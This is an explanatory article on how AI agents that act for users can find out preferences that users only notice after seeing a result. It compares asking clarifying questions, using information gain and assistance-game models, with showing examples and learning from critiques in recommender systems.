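# How AI agents should handle preferences that users discover only after seeing a wrong result

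## What it means for a preference to appear only after a wrong result

A delegated agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, including actions that change things in the world, such as booking a flight or editing a program's code. Users seldom tell the agent everything that matters to them. They leave out some things because they take them for granted and others because they have not thought of them. They notice some of these omissions only when the agent returns a result they do not want. In *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, Pu and Chen (2008) give the example of a traveller who does not think to mention intermediate airports until the system proposes a flight with a connection somewhere the traveller dislikes.

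Pu and Chen were writing about recommender systems, which suggest products for a person to choose from. A traveller using one can reject a suggestion and search again, but a delegated agent may already have bought the ticket. How such an agent should handle preferences like the one about the airport is unsettled, and depends largely on what was missing when the traveller made the request.

### Unspoken and triggered preferences

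The airport example has two possible explanations. In one, the traveller missed a connection at that airport last winter and swore never to change planes there again. She gave the agent her dates and budget but forgot to mention the airport. She would have named it if the agent had asked whether she wanted to avoid any airports. This is an unspoken preference, meaning one that the user already has and has not mentioned, but could state if asked.

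A triggered preference is one that a user forms or notices only on seeing an option, an explanation or a wrong result. For example, a traveller who has never heard of a particular airport might read on his itinerary that he would land at one terminal at eleven at night and leave from another at six in the morning, and find that he minds the connection. Asking him earlier which airports to avoid would not have revealed this, because he had nothing to report yet.

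Pu and Chen's term "hidden preferences" covers both travellers, but an agent has reason to distinguish unspoken preferences from triggered ones. A clarifying question, which the agent asks the user before it acts, can recover an unspoken preference but will usually miss a triggered one. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since much depends on the question's wording. Both travellers might have no answer to "Anything else I should know?" Both would answer "Would you spend a night between terminals to save 90 euros?", but the agent can ask that only once it has found the itinerary, and by then asking is hardly different from showing the option.

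### Four kinds of missing preference

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on online shopping and travel booking, sorts customer preferences more finely, into four kinds. The agent talks with a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer and follows set rules about what it reveals and when.

| Kind | The preference at the start | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
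| Hard underspecification | Firm and achievable, but the user has not mentioned it | A runner who wants new shoes does not give a size | Ask about it directly |
| Soft underspecification | The user has not mentioned it and would bend on it | A traveller is flexible about layovers but not about price | Find out which wishes can give way |
| Unachievable preference | The user wants something that is not on offer | A budget rules out every available flight | Report the problem and negotiate a substitute |
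| Triggered preference | Not yet formed | A traveller realises that they need checked luggage on seeing a fare that includes it | Bring up the feature unprompted |

The definition depends partly on scoring. For each preference, the agent receives a score from 0 to 1 based on how well the final purchase or booking meets it. The agent gets 0 for missing a hard preference and partial credit for missing a soft one. If a preference is unachievable, the agent gets the full score for securing the substitute the user would accept.

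The traveller who missed her connection has a hard preference if no saving would persuade her to change planes there again, and a soft one if a large enough saving would. The traveller facing a night between terminals has a triggered one. Substitutes are harder to classify. *ACCORD* includes the acceptable substitute in the simulated user's instructions from the start, and the simulated user withholds it until the agent reports that the first choice is unavailable. A real traveller may work out which connections are tolerable only after learning that no nonstop flight exists, in which case the unachievable preference would contain a triggered one.

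The triggered preferences are also in the script from the start, tagged so that the simulated user reveals them only if the agent mentions the feature. The test therefore treats a preference that does not exist yet as one the user is withholding. This is good enough for checking whether an agent mentions the feature at all, but it doesn't account for how the way an agent mentions it might affect what the user ends up wanting.

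### What a person needs in order to form a preference

The label "triggered" also covers cases that call for different kinds of help. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) separates them using a distinction from economics, which it traces to Nelson in 1970 and to Darby and Karni in 1973. People can judge search features, such as price or size, without help. For experience features they need examples, because they know what they like only when they see it. For credence features they need an explanation, because they lack the knowledge to form a view, as most shoppers would if they had to choose between viscose and lyocell.

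Their example is a novice buying hiking boots, who can give a size, a budget and a colour. The novice may not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects which terrain is safe to walk on, and so may be unable to answer questions about width or lug depth.

Saracay and colleagues turn this into a simple model. *F* is the set of features that could matter, and the user's preference state, *S*ₜ, is the subset on which the user has formed a preference by turn *t* of the conversation. They object that most existing systems assume an expert user, for whom *S*ₜ equals *F* from the first turn, so that every question gets a correct answer. In their model, *S*₁ is small. A feature joins the set when the agent's message addresses it in a way that suits its type. A question is enough for a search feature, an example also works for an experience feature, and a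 credence feature needs an explanation. At the end, the user judges the agent's proposal only on the features in the final set.

Showing a person a result brings out only the objections that the person knows enough to make. A connecting airport is a search feature for a frequent flyer who already has a list of places to avoid, and an experience feature for a traveller who objects to it only on reading the itinerary. But suppose that changing planes there requires a transit visa, and the traveller has never heard of transit visas. However long he studies the itinerary, he finds nothing wrong with it, so he approves the booking and discovers the problem at the check-in desk.

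Saracay and colleagues argue that a feature's type varies with the person, as in the airport example, whereas the economists' classification assigned each feature one type for all consumers. They concede that their model simplifies by assuming that a single message is enough to form a preference and that a preference never changes once formed. Real users may need to see an example before they realise that they need an explanation, and they may change their minds about a preference they had settled on.

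### Why people have no ready list

Many psychologists who study decisions hold that, in many cases, a preference does not exist until the person has to choose. This view goes further than attributing the preference's late appearance to forgetfulness or ignorance. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the research behind it. The classical theory of choice assumes that a person has a complete ranking of the options and picks the top one. If so, the ranking should be the same however it is measured, a principle that theorists call procedure invariance.

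The way people are asked for a preference can change the answer. When offered one bet with a high chance of a modest win and another with a low chance of a large win, many people choose the safer bet but demand a higher price to sell the riskier one. Slovic favours the explanation that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money at stake, while choosing gives more weight to the odds, so the two methods produce opposite rankings. Economists who doubted the finding raised the stakes and tightened the controls, but the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

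Slovic concluded that people often build a preference as they answer. Following Payne, Bettman and Johnson, he denied that they read it off a "master list". Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, attribute the lack of such a list to people's limited capacity for processing information. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people infer a specific preference from more basic values, using whatever cues they can find. The airport example fits this account well. Hardly anyone keeps a ranking of the world's transfer airports. A traveller has broader wishes, such as sleeping that night and arriving with his luggage, and works out what they imply for a particular airport when it comes up.

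Slovic applies the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. By contrast, someone who flies the same route every month has had repetition and feedback, so she can probably say in advance what she wants.

Where the claim does hold, the way an agent presents its results can affect what the user prefers. If the traveller notices a dislike he had all along, the wording of the itinerary should make little difference. If he forms the preference on the spot, the wording becomes one of his cues, and he may judge the same flight differently when it is described as a "short overnight stop" than as "seven hours between terminals". Fischhoff and colleagues warn that the world supplying the cues may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Slovic cites advice that designers of environmental policy surveys should think of themselves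 as architects of people's values, not as archaeologists uncovering them. An agent that shows options to an undecided user is in much the same position, whether or not its developers intended it.

Software engineers came to a similar view from practice. Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, described users who cannot tell developers what they want but say, "I'll know it when I see it". In Boehm's *Spiral Development* (2000), people say this when asked to specify the screen layout of a new decision-support system, which is a reason not to fix all requirements before building anything.

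The same report describes a written requirement that turned out to be mistaken. In the early 1980s the contractor TRW and a government customer, relying largely on surveys of users' needs, wrote a response time of under one second into the contract for a large information system. A system that met this requirement would have cost nearly $100 million. The two then built a prototype and found that a response time of four seconds would satisfy users 90 percent of the time, which allowed a design costing $30 million. So an adequate result can also change a user's mind, by showing that a stated requirement was never needed.

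Simply building something and waiting for complaints assumes that the product will stay easy to change. Boehm did not recommend this approach, and he gave examples of products that become hard to change, such as a makeshift set of equipment codes that a company adopts as its official standard. An airline ticket may be just as hard to change.

### Why delegation makes the problem worse

Someone who books a flight on a comparison site scrolls past dozens of itineraries and learns in passing that some routes involve a night at an airport and that a nonstop flight costs a little more. SmartClient, an early travel planner that Pu and Chen describe, displayed up to 30 itineraries as soon as the user had stated a few initial preferences, and each one could help the user notice another preference. Someone who delegates the booking sees only one itinerary, or perhaps just a confirmation.

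Even people who browse can miss chances to discover their preferences. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a shopper who asks for a laptop with a low price and a long battery life. The best matches are all likely to be standard models weighing around three kilograms, so the shopper doesn't learn that weight varies much and may never express a preference about it. An agent that compares the products itself and returns only its best match gives the user even less to react to than this shopper's page of results.

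Delegation also delays the discovery, since a traveller who would have noticed a bad connection while browsing may now see it only after paying. The traveller also has no alternatives to compare it with. If the confirmation shows an airport they dislike, they cannot tell whether the agent passed over a nonstop flight for 40 euros more or there was no other route, so they do not know whether objecting is worthwhile.

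Not knowing a user's preference usually does no harm. If the agent books a nonstop flight, for example, it doesn't matter which transfer airports the traveller prefers. An agent therefore needs to know only the preferences that would change what it does. The difficulty is that the agent knows how the available flights differ, while the user knows, or could work out, which differences matter.

An agent can handle this problem in three main ways. It can ask the user clarifying questions until it knows enough to book. It can show a draft that does not yet commit the user to anything, or book the flight, and in either case learn from what the user rejects. Or it can infer what the user would want from earlier trips, the choices of similar people or general knowledge of how people like to travel, and book the flight without asking.

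## The case for asking before acting

A traveller who never wants to change planes at a certain airport again could tell the agent so in a few seconds. If the agent doesn't ask, she may end up with a ticket through that airport that she cannot return. People who favour asking generalise from cases like hers and argue that an agent unsure of what its user wants should treat that uncertainty as a reason to ask, because answering a question is usually less trouble than living with a mistake.

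### Uncertainty as a reason to consult

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the most general version of the argument. Because people may not be able to articulate their values and needs, he proposes that designers stop giving machines a fixed goal. A machine's only objective should instead be to satisfy human preferences, and it should start out uncertain what those are.

Russell and three co-authors had already expressed the idea as a game, now usually called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). The players are a human and a robot. The human knows the value of a parameter, θ, which determines how good each outcome is. The robot knows only how probable the different values of θ are. Each player sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot can therefore do well only by finding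 out what the human wants, and the human gains by helping it. Asking questions is a good strategy in this game, so nobody has to program it as a rule. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell lists what the robot does in the game's solutions: it asks questions, asks permission, defers to the human and allows the human to switch it off.

In older methods, a robot watched a person and inferred their goal, assuming that the person was working efficiently and ignoring the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never learns where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. In an assistance game, the person can explain these things, and the robot can ask what the button with the steam symbol is for.

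A person can even mislead a robot by choosing without considering what it will infer. In an example from Russell's slides, a human values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. She can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she were working alone, her best choice would be two staples, worth $1.02. But if she makes two staples here, the robot will conclude that she prefers them and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up two cents, but the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. The robot could have learned the same thing by asking her.

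For years researchers could solve only small versions of such games. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies allowed for around ten possible goals or fewer, while its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) adds efficient methods for both players to learn to play nearly optimally over many rounds.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) illustrates the benefit of asking with a robot that can carry out an action at once, drop it, or announce it and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Suppose an agent has found a flight. It estimates an 80 percent chance that booking would leave the traveller 100 euros better off, and a 20 percent chance that she has an objection that would leave her 300 euros worse off. Booking at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 euros on average, and dropping the flight is worth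 nothing. If the agent describes the flight and waits, she accepts it in the good case and refuses it in the bad one, so asking is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 euros on average. The 60-euro difference between asking and booking at once is the value of information, which is how much the agent expects its choice to improve because of what it learns, before subtracting the cost of learning it.

With the same stakes, an agent that is 99 percent sure of the flight still gains 3 euros on average by waiting, though avoiding the interruption may be worth more than that to the traveller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the expected gain is never negative if the human always decides in her own interest, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

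The proof in "The Off-Switch Game" that a robot gains by waiting for human approval assumes that the human chooses well. The paper gives the counterexample of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. If the human can make mistakes, the robot gains less from waiting, and a robot that is confident enough does better to act on its own. An adult can also choose badly for lack of a single fact, like a traveller who approves an itinerary because he has never heard of transit visas.

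### How an agent chooses a question

An agent that has decided to ask still has to choose among a great many possible questions. The standard method begins with a set of hypotheses about the user, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. For every candidate question, the agent works out the possible answers, how likely each one is, and how it would revise the weights after hearing it. It then asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use this quantity, the expected information gain, as the ideal for an agent's questions. In simplified notation it is:

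Gain(*Q*) = *H*(*G*) − Σₐ *P*(*a* | *Q*) × *H*(*G* | *Q*, *a*)

*G* is the user's goal, *a* is a possible answer to question *Q*, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For *N* equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is log₂ *N*.

Suppose a traveller's wishes consist of four yes-or-no matters: whether she accepts a connection, whether she has a bag to check, whether she can leave before eight in the morning, and whether she needs a refundable ticket. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible profiles. If the agent considers them equally likely, its uncertainty is 4 bits. Asking about the bag leaves eight profiles, or 3 bits, whichever answer she gives. Three more questions that each halve the number of profiles leave only one.

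Now suppose the agent asks, "Do you want a refundable nonstop flight after eight, with a checked bag?" A yes would identify the user's profile, but the chance of a yes is only 1 in 16. A no leaves 15 profiles, or 3.91 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 4 − (15/16 × 3.91) = 0.34 bits, about a third of the gain from the question about the bag. An agent that asked about one profile at a time would need 8.4 questions on average instead of four.

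| Profiles that fit a yes | Profiles that fit a no | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.34 |

How much the agent learns from a question also depends on how likely each answer is. If the agent knows that nine in ten travellers accept a connection, asking about connections yields only 0.47 bits of information, because it could usually have guessed the answer.

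Language models do not always ask the broad questions that this calculation favours. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) compares the task to the game of 20 Questions. In one of its tests, a simulated user who avoids spicy food wants restaurant tips for Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked about diet only in its fifth, after straying into the regions of India, the dishes of Maharashtra and the festival calendar. Success rates in the benchmark ranged from 32 to 98 percent, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. All four models tested were small or inexpensive, and newer models have since overtaken them.

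Bits measure how much the agent learns, not how much the user benefits. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. The paper therefore values a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the final result, as in the 60-euro calculation. By that standard, a question that almost everyone answers the same way can be the best one to ask. Few travellers need a wheelchair to reach the gate, so asking about it yields little information on average, but a 40-minute connection may be impossible for a traveller who does.

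A question that is informative to a robot can also confuse the person answering it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) describe a robot that has learned where to stack each dish but not how high to carry it. If it chooses questions only for the information they provide, it keeps showing the user movements that differ in height, and onlookers often find such questions arbitrary and misleading. *Asking Easy Questions* adjusts the information-gain formula to account for the person's ability to answer. The robot then looks for questions that it is uncertain about but the user can answer confidently. In simulations and a user study, this made the questions easier and helped the robot learn faster.

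### Open-ended questions from a language model

All these calculations need a list of hypotheses, and nobody can list everything a user might care about. A language model can ask questions without such a list. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. This is early work. The main experiments used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers prompted it to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, rather than having it calculate information gain.

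The study tested three ways for a model to ask users about their preferences. In the first, the model made up examples for the user to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine they might want to read. In the second, it asked yes-or-no questions. In the third, it asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the user has and what makes them enjoyable. For comparison, some participants wrote their own instructions for the model, and in the test on articles, others labelled real news stories.

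The preregistered experiments had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject. Each participant spent up to five minutes on one method and then judged new cases, and the model tried to predict those judgments. In content recommendation, the cases were 16 newspaper and magazine articles. In moral reasoning, they were 28 situations in which someone might steal a loaf of bread. In email validation, participants decided whether each of 54 addresses was well formed, which tests what people believe more than what they want. The score compared the probability the model gave to the participant's actual answer with the probability it gave before any interaction, and was higher for methods that improved quickly.

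Open-ended questions did better than the alternatives in content recommendation and email validation, and about as well as participants' own instructions in moral reasoning. The email result is the least certain, because only the format with made-up examples did significantly better than no interaction. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less.

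The design is directly relevant to delegation because participants judged cases they had not seen while answering the questions. Five minutes of questions revealed part of what later determined their reactions. The questions also do not seem to have changed what people wanted on average, since roughly the same share of participants answered yes to each case whether they had talked to the model or written instructions. Individual participants could still have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the shares the same.

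### Training models to ask

GATE relied on prompting, which later work found to be a poor way to teach a model when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested models on questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model prompted to choose between asking and answering sought clarification more often on clear questions (about 41 percent) than on ambiguous ones (about 33 percent).

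Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for a correct final answer and adds two further rewards:

- For *how* to ask, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The more the reply raises that probability, the higher the reward.
- For *when* to ask, the model gains 0.3 points if it asks about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous question without asking, or asks about a clear one.

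In tests with a simulated user, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for when and how to ask for clarification scored 0.795 out of 1 for answer accuracy. The same model given ordinary fine-tuning instead scored 0.581 and never asked. The reward-trained model asked for clarification on 87 percent of ambiguous questions and 26 percent of clear ones. Without the reward for when to ask, it asked on only 17 percent of ambiguous questions. Without the reward for how to ask, it still asked fairly often, but its answers after asking were less accurate. In the carryforward example, an untrained model asked for "more context", and the user just repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant.

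Only about 16 percent of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous, so a model that asks about 26 percent of the clear ones would interrupt users unnecessarily more often than not. In 100 requests, it would ask for clarification on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous questions and 22 of the 84 clear ones.

Deng and colleagues applied a similar idea to agents that use tools. They trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, called a clarifier, to work alongside an agent on retail and airline tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark. After the agent uses a tool, such as an order lookup, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent. It earns a reward if the answer raises the probability it assigns to the user's true goal, and no reward for staying silent. In training, the simulated user revealed a detail only in reply to a specific, relevant question. If the user had been more forthcoming,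 the clarifier could have earned rewards for vague questions.

With the trained clarifier, the average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, and the agents took 0.3 more steps. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the agents did slightly worse than with no questions. When the researchers raised the limit on the trained clarifier's questions, success peaked at a moderate number of questions and then levelled off or fell.

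Missing information explains little of why the success rates are low. One agent completed 15.4 percent of tasks without a clarifier, 17.8 percent with the trained clarifier, and 18.0 percent when given the user's full instructions from the start. Asking therefore made up for nearly all of this agent's loss from vague instructions, and most of its failures had other causes.

CIGAsk and the clarifier were tested only with simulated users, but Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their trained model with people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details in each, and turned the rest into an ordinary request for an image. During training, their eight-billion-parameter model could ask a simulated user one question per hidden detail, and it was rewarded for the share of those details it recovered. That share rose from 27.7 percent before training to 78.2 percent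 after it. When the model could not ask questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. When the trained model could decide for itself when to stop asking, it usually asked too few questions and recovered less.

In the preregistered human study, 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, they wrote a request meant to reproduce a photograph, then answered the model's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered fewer questions per round (2.81, against 4.90 with the untrained model) and finished sooner (440 seconds, against 534), but their exchanges were longer (267 words, against 195). The final images were slightly closer to the photographs than the images from the initial requests. On an automatic similarity score where identical images get 1, the improvement was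 0.0160 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one.

The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so although they sometimes forgot to mention a detail, they could answer any question about it. The study therefore shows that trained questions can recover unspoken preferences from real people. It does not test triggered preferences, and the researchers say that delegation may often involve uncertain or changing preferences.

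### Asking which side effects are acceptable

An agent can also ask what it may change on the way to the result. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) observe in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* that users lack the time, patience or foresight to list everything an agent must leave alone. Their agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know about. It treats the unknown features as forbidden until the user gives permission to change them.

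Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user, so the agent first works out which ones could matter. In one paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a room. It first assumes that it may change anything, and finds that the fastest route crosses a clean carpet. It then plans again as if the carpet were off limits, and the best route now involves moving a box and opening a door. It repeats this until no new features turn up, which leaves a carpet, two boxes and a door to ask about. It can ignore a third box and another door because no best route would disturb them. A travel-booking agent could similarly ask about a hotel reservation if its cheapest plan involves cancelling it, and skip asking about the traveller's frequent-flyer points if no plan would use them.

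When the agent can ask about only a few of the relevant features, Zhang and colleagues choose the set with the smallest maximum regret. A set's maximum regret is the most the agent could lose, under any permissions the user might give, by asking about that set instead of another. The method does not require an estimate of how likely the user is to say yes. Over 1,500 simulated trials with carpets in random places, it found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less computing time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when there were many relevant carpets and the robot could ask about only a few.

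This version assumes the robot already knows one safe route. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops that assumption and aims to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average.

Asking before acting suits users who forget to mention things, because the agent finds the possible objection in its own plan and the user only has to confirm or reject it. But the agent can ask only about features it represents. In one of the paper's examples, a housekeeping robot leaves a door open and the cat gets out. A robot that tracks doors but not cats can ask whether the door may stay open, but it cannot warn the user that the cat might get out.

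### The assumption that the user can answer

All of these methods assume that the user has an answer to give. In an assistance game, the human knows θ from the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explicitly assumes that the human knows the true goal and the robot has to infer it. CIGAsk and the clarifier were trained with simulated users whose instructions contained the full goal. Saracay and colleagues' objection to assuming an expert user also applies here, because a traveller who has no opinion about an airport fits none of the agent's weighted profiles.

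Defenders of asking reply that a question can supply what the user lacks by including an example, like the earlier question about a night between terminals, or by explaining what is at stake. People teaching a robot can attend to only so much at once, so they convey some aspects of a task badly. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested a robot that infers which aspects those were, asks about them and explains what the person should pay attention to. In simulations with few questions, the targeted questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8 percent. In a user study, the questions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective.

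The email task in the GATE experiments also supports this reply. On that task, the only format that did significantly better than no interaction had the model make up addresses and ask whether each was valid. Few people can recite the rules for a valid email address, but many will object when they see one with two @ signs.

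## The case for showing a result and learning from its rejection

Many travellers could not list everything that makes an itinerary acceptable, but they know within seconds that they do not want an overnight layover. People who favour showing a concrete result conclude that it is often the best way to ask what a user wants. An itinerary shows the traveller the price, airports, departure time and baggage rules together, and he only has to say what is wrong with it.

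A user who objects to an overnight stop reveals the same preference whether the agent has shown a draft itinerary or already bought the ticket, but acting on that preference may be expensive after the purchase.

### Questions that get the wrong answer

People who have no answer to a question often give one anyway. Pu and Chen describe a driver who needs room for luggage and asks for a minivan. She may never see the station wagons that would have served her just as well. Decision theorists call the minivan a means objective, because she wants it only to carry her luggage.

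Viappiani and colleagues show how a question can produce a means objective. A student wants unfurnished housing and does not care whether it is a room, a studio or an apartment. A form requires her to choose one, so she picks an apartment because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The system then ranks apartments above the unfurnished studio near the university that would have suited her best.

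More precise questions are harder to answer. In one classical method, an analyst asks whether the person would rather have 30 square metres of space an hour from the city centre or 20 square metres five minutes away, other things being equal, and then asks many similar questions. Even professionals give incomplete and inconsistent answers without training.

### How example critiquing works

Researchers on recommender systems developed an alternative called example critiquing, which Pu and Chen trace to a 1982 paper by Williams and Tou on helping novices search a database. The system shows examples, and the user critiques them by saying what should differ, such as "cheaper" or "not through that airport". A critique is more useful than a plain rejection. A traveller who rejects a flight that leaves at six in the morning and connects at a disliked airport has told the agent only that something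 is wrong. "Not through that airport" rules out every flight that goes there and keeps the early departures available.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The user states whatever preferences come to mind, such as a low price.
2. The system ranks the options by those preferences and shows the best few.
3. The user accepts an option or critiques it.
4. The system adds the critique to its model of the user's preferences and goes back to step 2.

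Viappiani and colleagues illustrate this with a student choosing among seven places to live:

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| C | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| D | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| E | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| F | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| G | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

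The student asks for the lowest rent. She would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but hasn't mentioned either wish. The system shows her A, the cheapest. When she objects that A is furnished, the system offers C. When she objects that C is too far away, it offers D, which suits her best.

She reaches D only because the system keeps a record of her critiques. Some early systems kept no such record. From the options that fixed the latest complaint, they picked the one most like the current option. In such a system, her complaint about distance leads from C to G, another unfurnished apartment, which costs 800 francs. She objects to the price, and the system takes her back to C. She can repeat this loop indefinitely without seeing D.

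Treating every critique as an absolute rule would cause a different problem, since no option may satisfy them all. Viappiani and colleagues therefore store each critique as a soft constraint, a function that gives an option a penalty for falling short. If a student wants at least 30 square metres but could live with slightly less, the penalty for an area of *x* square metres might be:

- 0 if *x* is more than 30
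- 0.2 × (30 − *x*) if *x* is between 25 and 30
- 1 if *x* is less than 25

A flat of 28 square metres gets a penalty of 0.4. The system can add up the penalties and put the option with the lowest total first. The student can revise or withdraw a constraint at any time. In studies that Pu and Chen cite, every user changed at least one initial preference during the search.

Standard penalties never fit a person exactly, so the system shows several options to compensate. According to Pu and Chen, 5 to 20 options are usually enough to include the best one if the user has stated no more than five preferences, however large the catalogue is. An agent searching thousands of flights would not need to show more options than one searching a hundred.

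### Who writes the critique

Users can write their own critiques, which is called user-initiated critiquing, or pick from a list, which is called system-suggested critiquing. In the FindMe systems of the 1990s, the list was a fixed set of buttons such as "cheaper" and "nicer". A unit critique changes one feature, while a compound critique changes several together. A compound critique such as "cheaper, with less memory" shows the shopper that the lower price has a drawback.

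Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Dynamic Critiquing* (2004), generated compound critiques automatically. Their system compares each remaining computer with the one on screen, feature by feature, and records which values are higher and which are lower. It then finds recurring combinations with an algorithm that retailers use to find goods that customers buy together. Selecting a combination that fits few of the remaining computers eliminates most of the catalogue. They tested the system on simulated shoppers, who never picked a critique that excluded the computer they were looking for. Offering the five rarest combinations cut the average session from 5.89 rounds to 3.8. Offering the five most common ones cut it only to 5.68, although the shoppers selected them more often.

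Pu and Chen report a trial with real people in which frequent users of compound critiques, which the system suggests, needed 6 rounds, while less frequent users needed 29. However, the frequent users had chosen to rely on the suggestions and may have found them unusually well suited to their needs. Chen and Pu (2006) compared suggested critiques directly with ones people wrote themselves in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*. People made more accurate decisions with less mental effort when they wrote their own critiques, though 36.1 percent preferred the suggested ones.

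*Hybrid Critiquing-based Recommender Systems* (Chen and Pu, 2007) tested combining suggested critiques with critiques that users compose themselves. One group of 18 people could change single features or pick suggested compound critiques. Another 18 had the suggestions plus a panel for composing critiques of any kind. Everyone chose a camera or a tablet computer, then looked through the whole catalogue for something they liked better. With the panel, 66.7 percent kept their original choice, compared with 33.3 percent without it. The panel group needed 4.61 rounds instead of 11.06, but no less time (5.5 minutes, compared with 5). Most people in that group composed their last critique themselves, and Chen and Pu infer that suggestions help mainly at the start, when people know little about the products.

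Suggestions are also more useful if they reflect what the person has already said. *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems* (Chen and Pu, 2010) tested this on 44 people, all of whom could also write their own critiques. People with tailored suggestions used them in 54.3 percent of rounds, compared with 23.4 percent for people whose suggestions reflected only the catalogue. The tailored group also finished in 4.07 minutes instead of 5.98 and saw more than twice as many products. They were no more confident in their choices, and the experiment did not measure whether they chose better.

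A conversational agent can combine these methods with questions. Chen's *Critiquing-based Recommender Systems and User Experiences* describes ExpertClerk, a sales assistant from 2001 that asks a few questions and then shows three contrasting garments. It explains, for example, that one costs twice as much because it is silk and the others are polyester. The shopper might reply that one of them is too dark. If too many garments still match, ExpertClerk uses entropy to choose a question that narrows them down.

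### Options chosen to provoke a preference

Critiquing works only if the options shown prompt a critique. A shopper who sees only three-kilogram laptops has no reason to mention weight. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions, chosen by what they call the look-ahead principle. Each suggestion should have a high chance of becoming the best option if the user states one more preference, even though it isn't the best under those stated so far. The principle assumes that people state a preference only when they expect doing so to get them a better option.

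The calculation uses a standard test. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. While the student has mentioned only rent, D fails the test because A and B are cheaper. The system estimates how likely a preference about each other feature would be to change that:

- **Furnishing:** A and B are furnished and D is not. A student who cares about furnishing might want either, so the chance is 0.5.
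- **Type:** A and B are rooms and D is a studio. The paper again puts the chance at 0.5.
- **Distance:** D is 5 minutes away and A is 17. D benefits if the student's limit lies between the two, a span of 12 minutes out of the 30 that separate the nearest option from the farthest. That gives 0.4, which the system halves because she might want to live farther away, leaving 0.2.

The system also assumes a 50 percent chance that she has a preference about any given feature. The probability that none of the three brings D back into consideration is (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.506, so D scores 0.494. C scores 0.451. G scores zero, because D is closer, unfurnished and cheaper, and C is a cheaper apartment.

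Simpler strategies do worse here. Showing the extremes would bring up F, which is two minutes from the university but is furnished and costs 700 francs. The student could then conclude that living nearby is unaffordable. Showing the option most unlike A would bring up E, although C is a cheaper unfurnished apartment.

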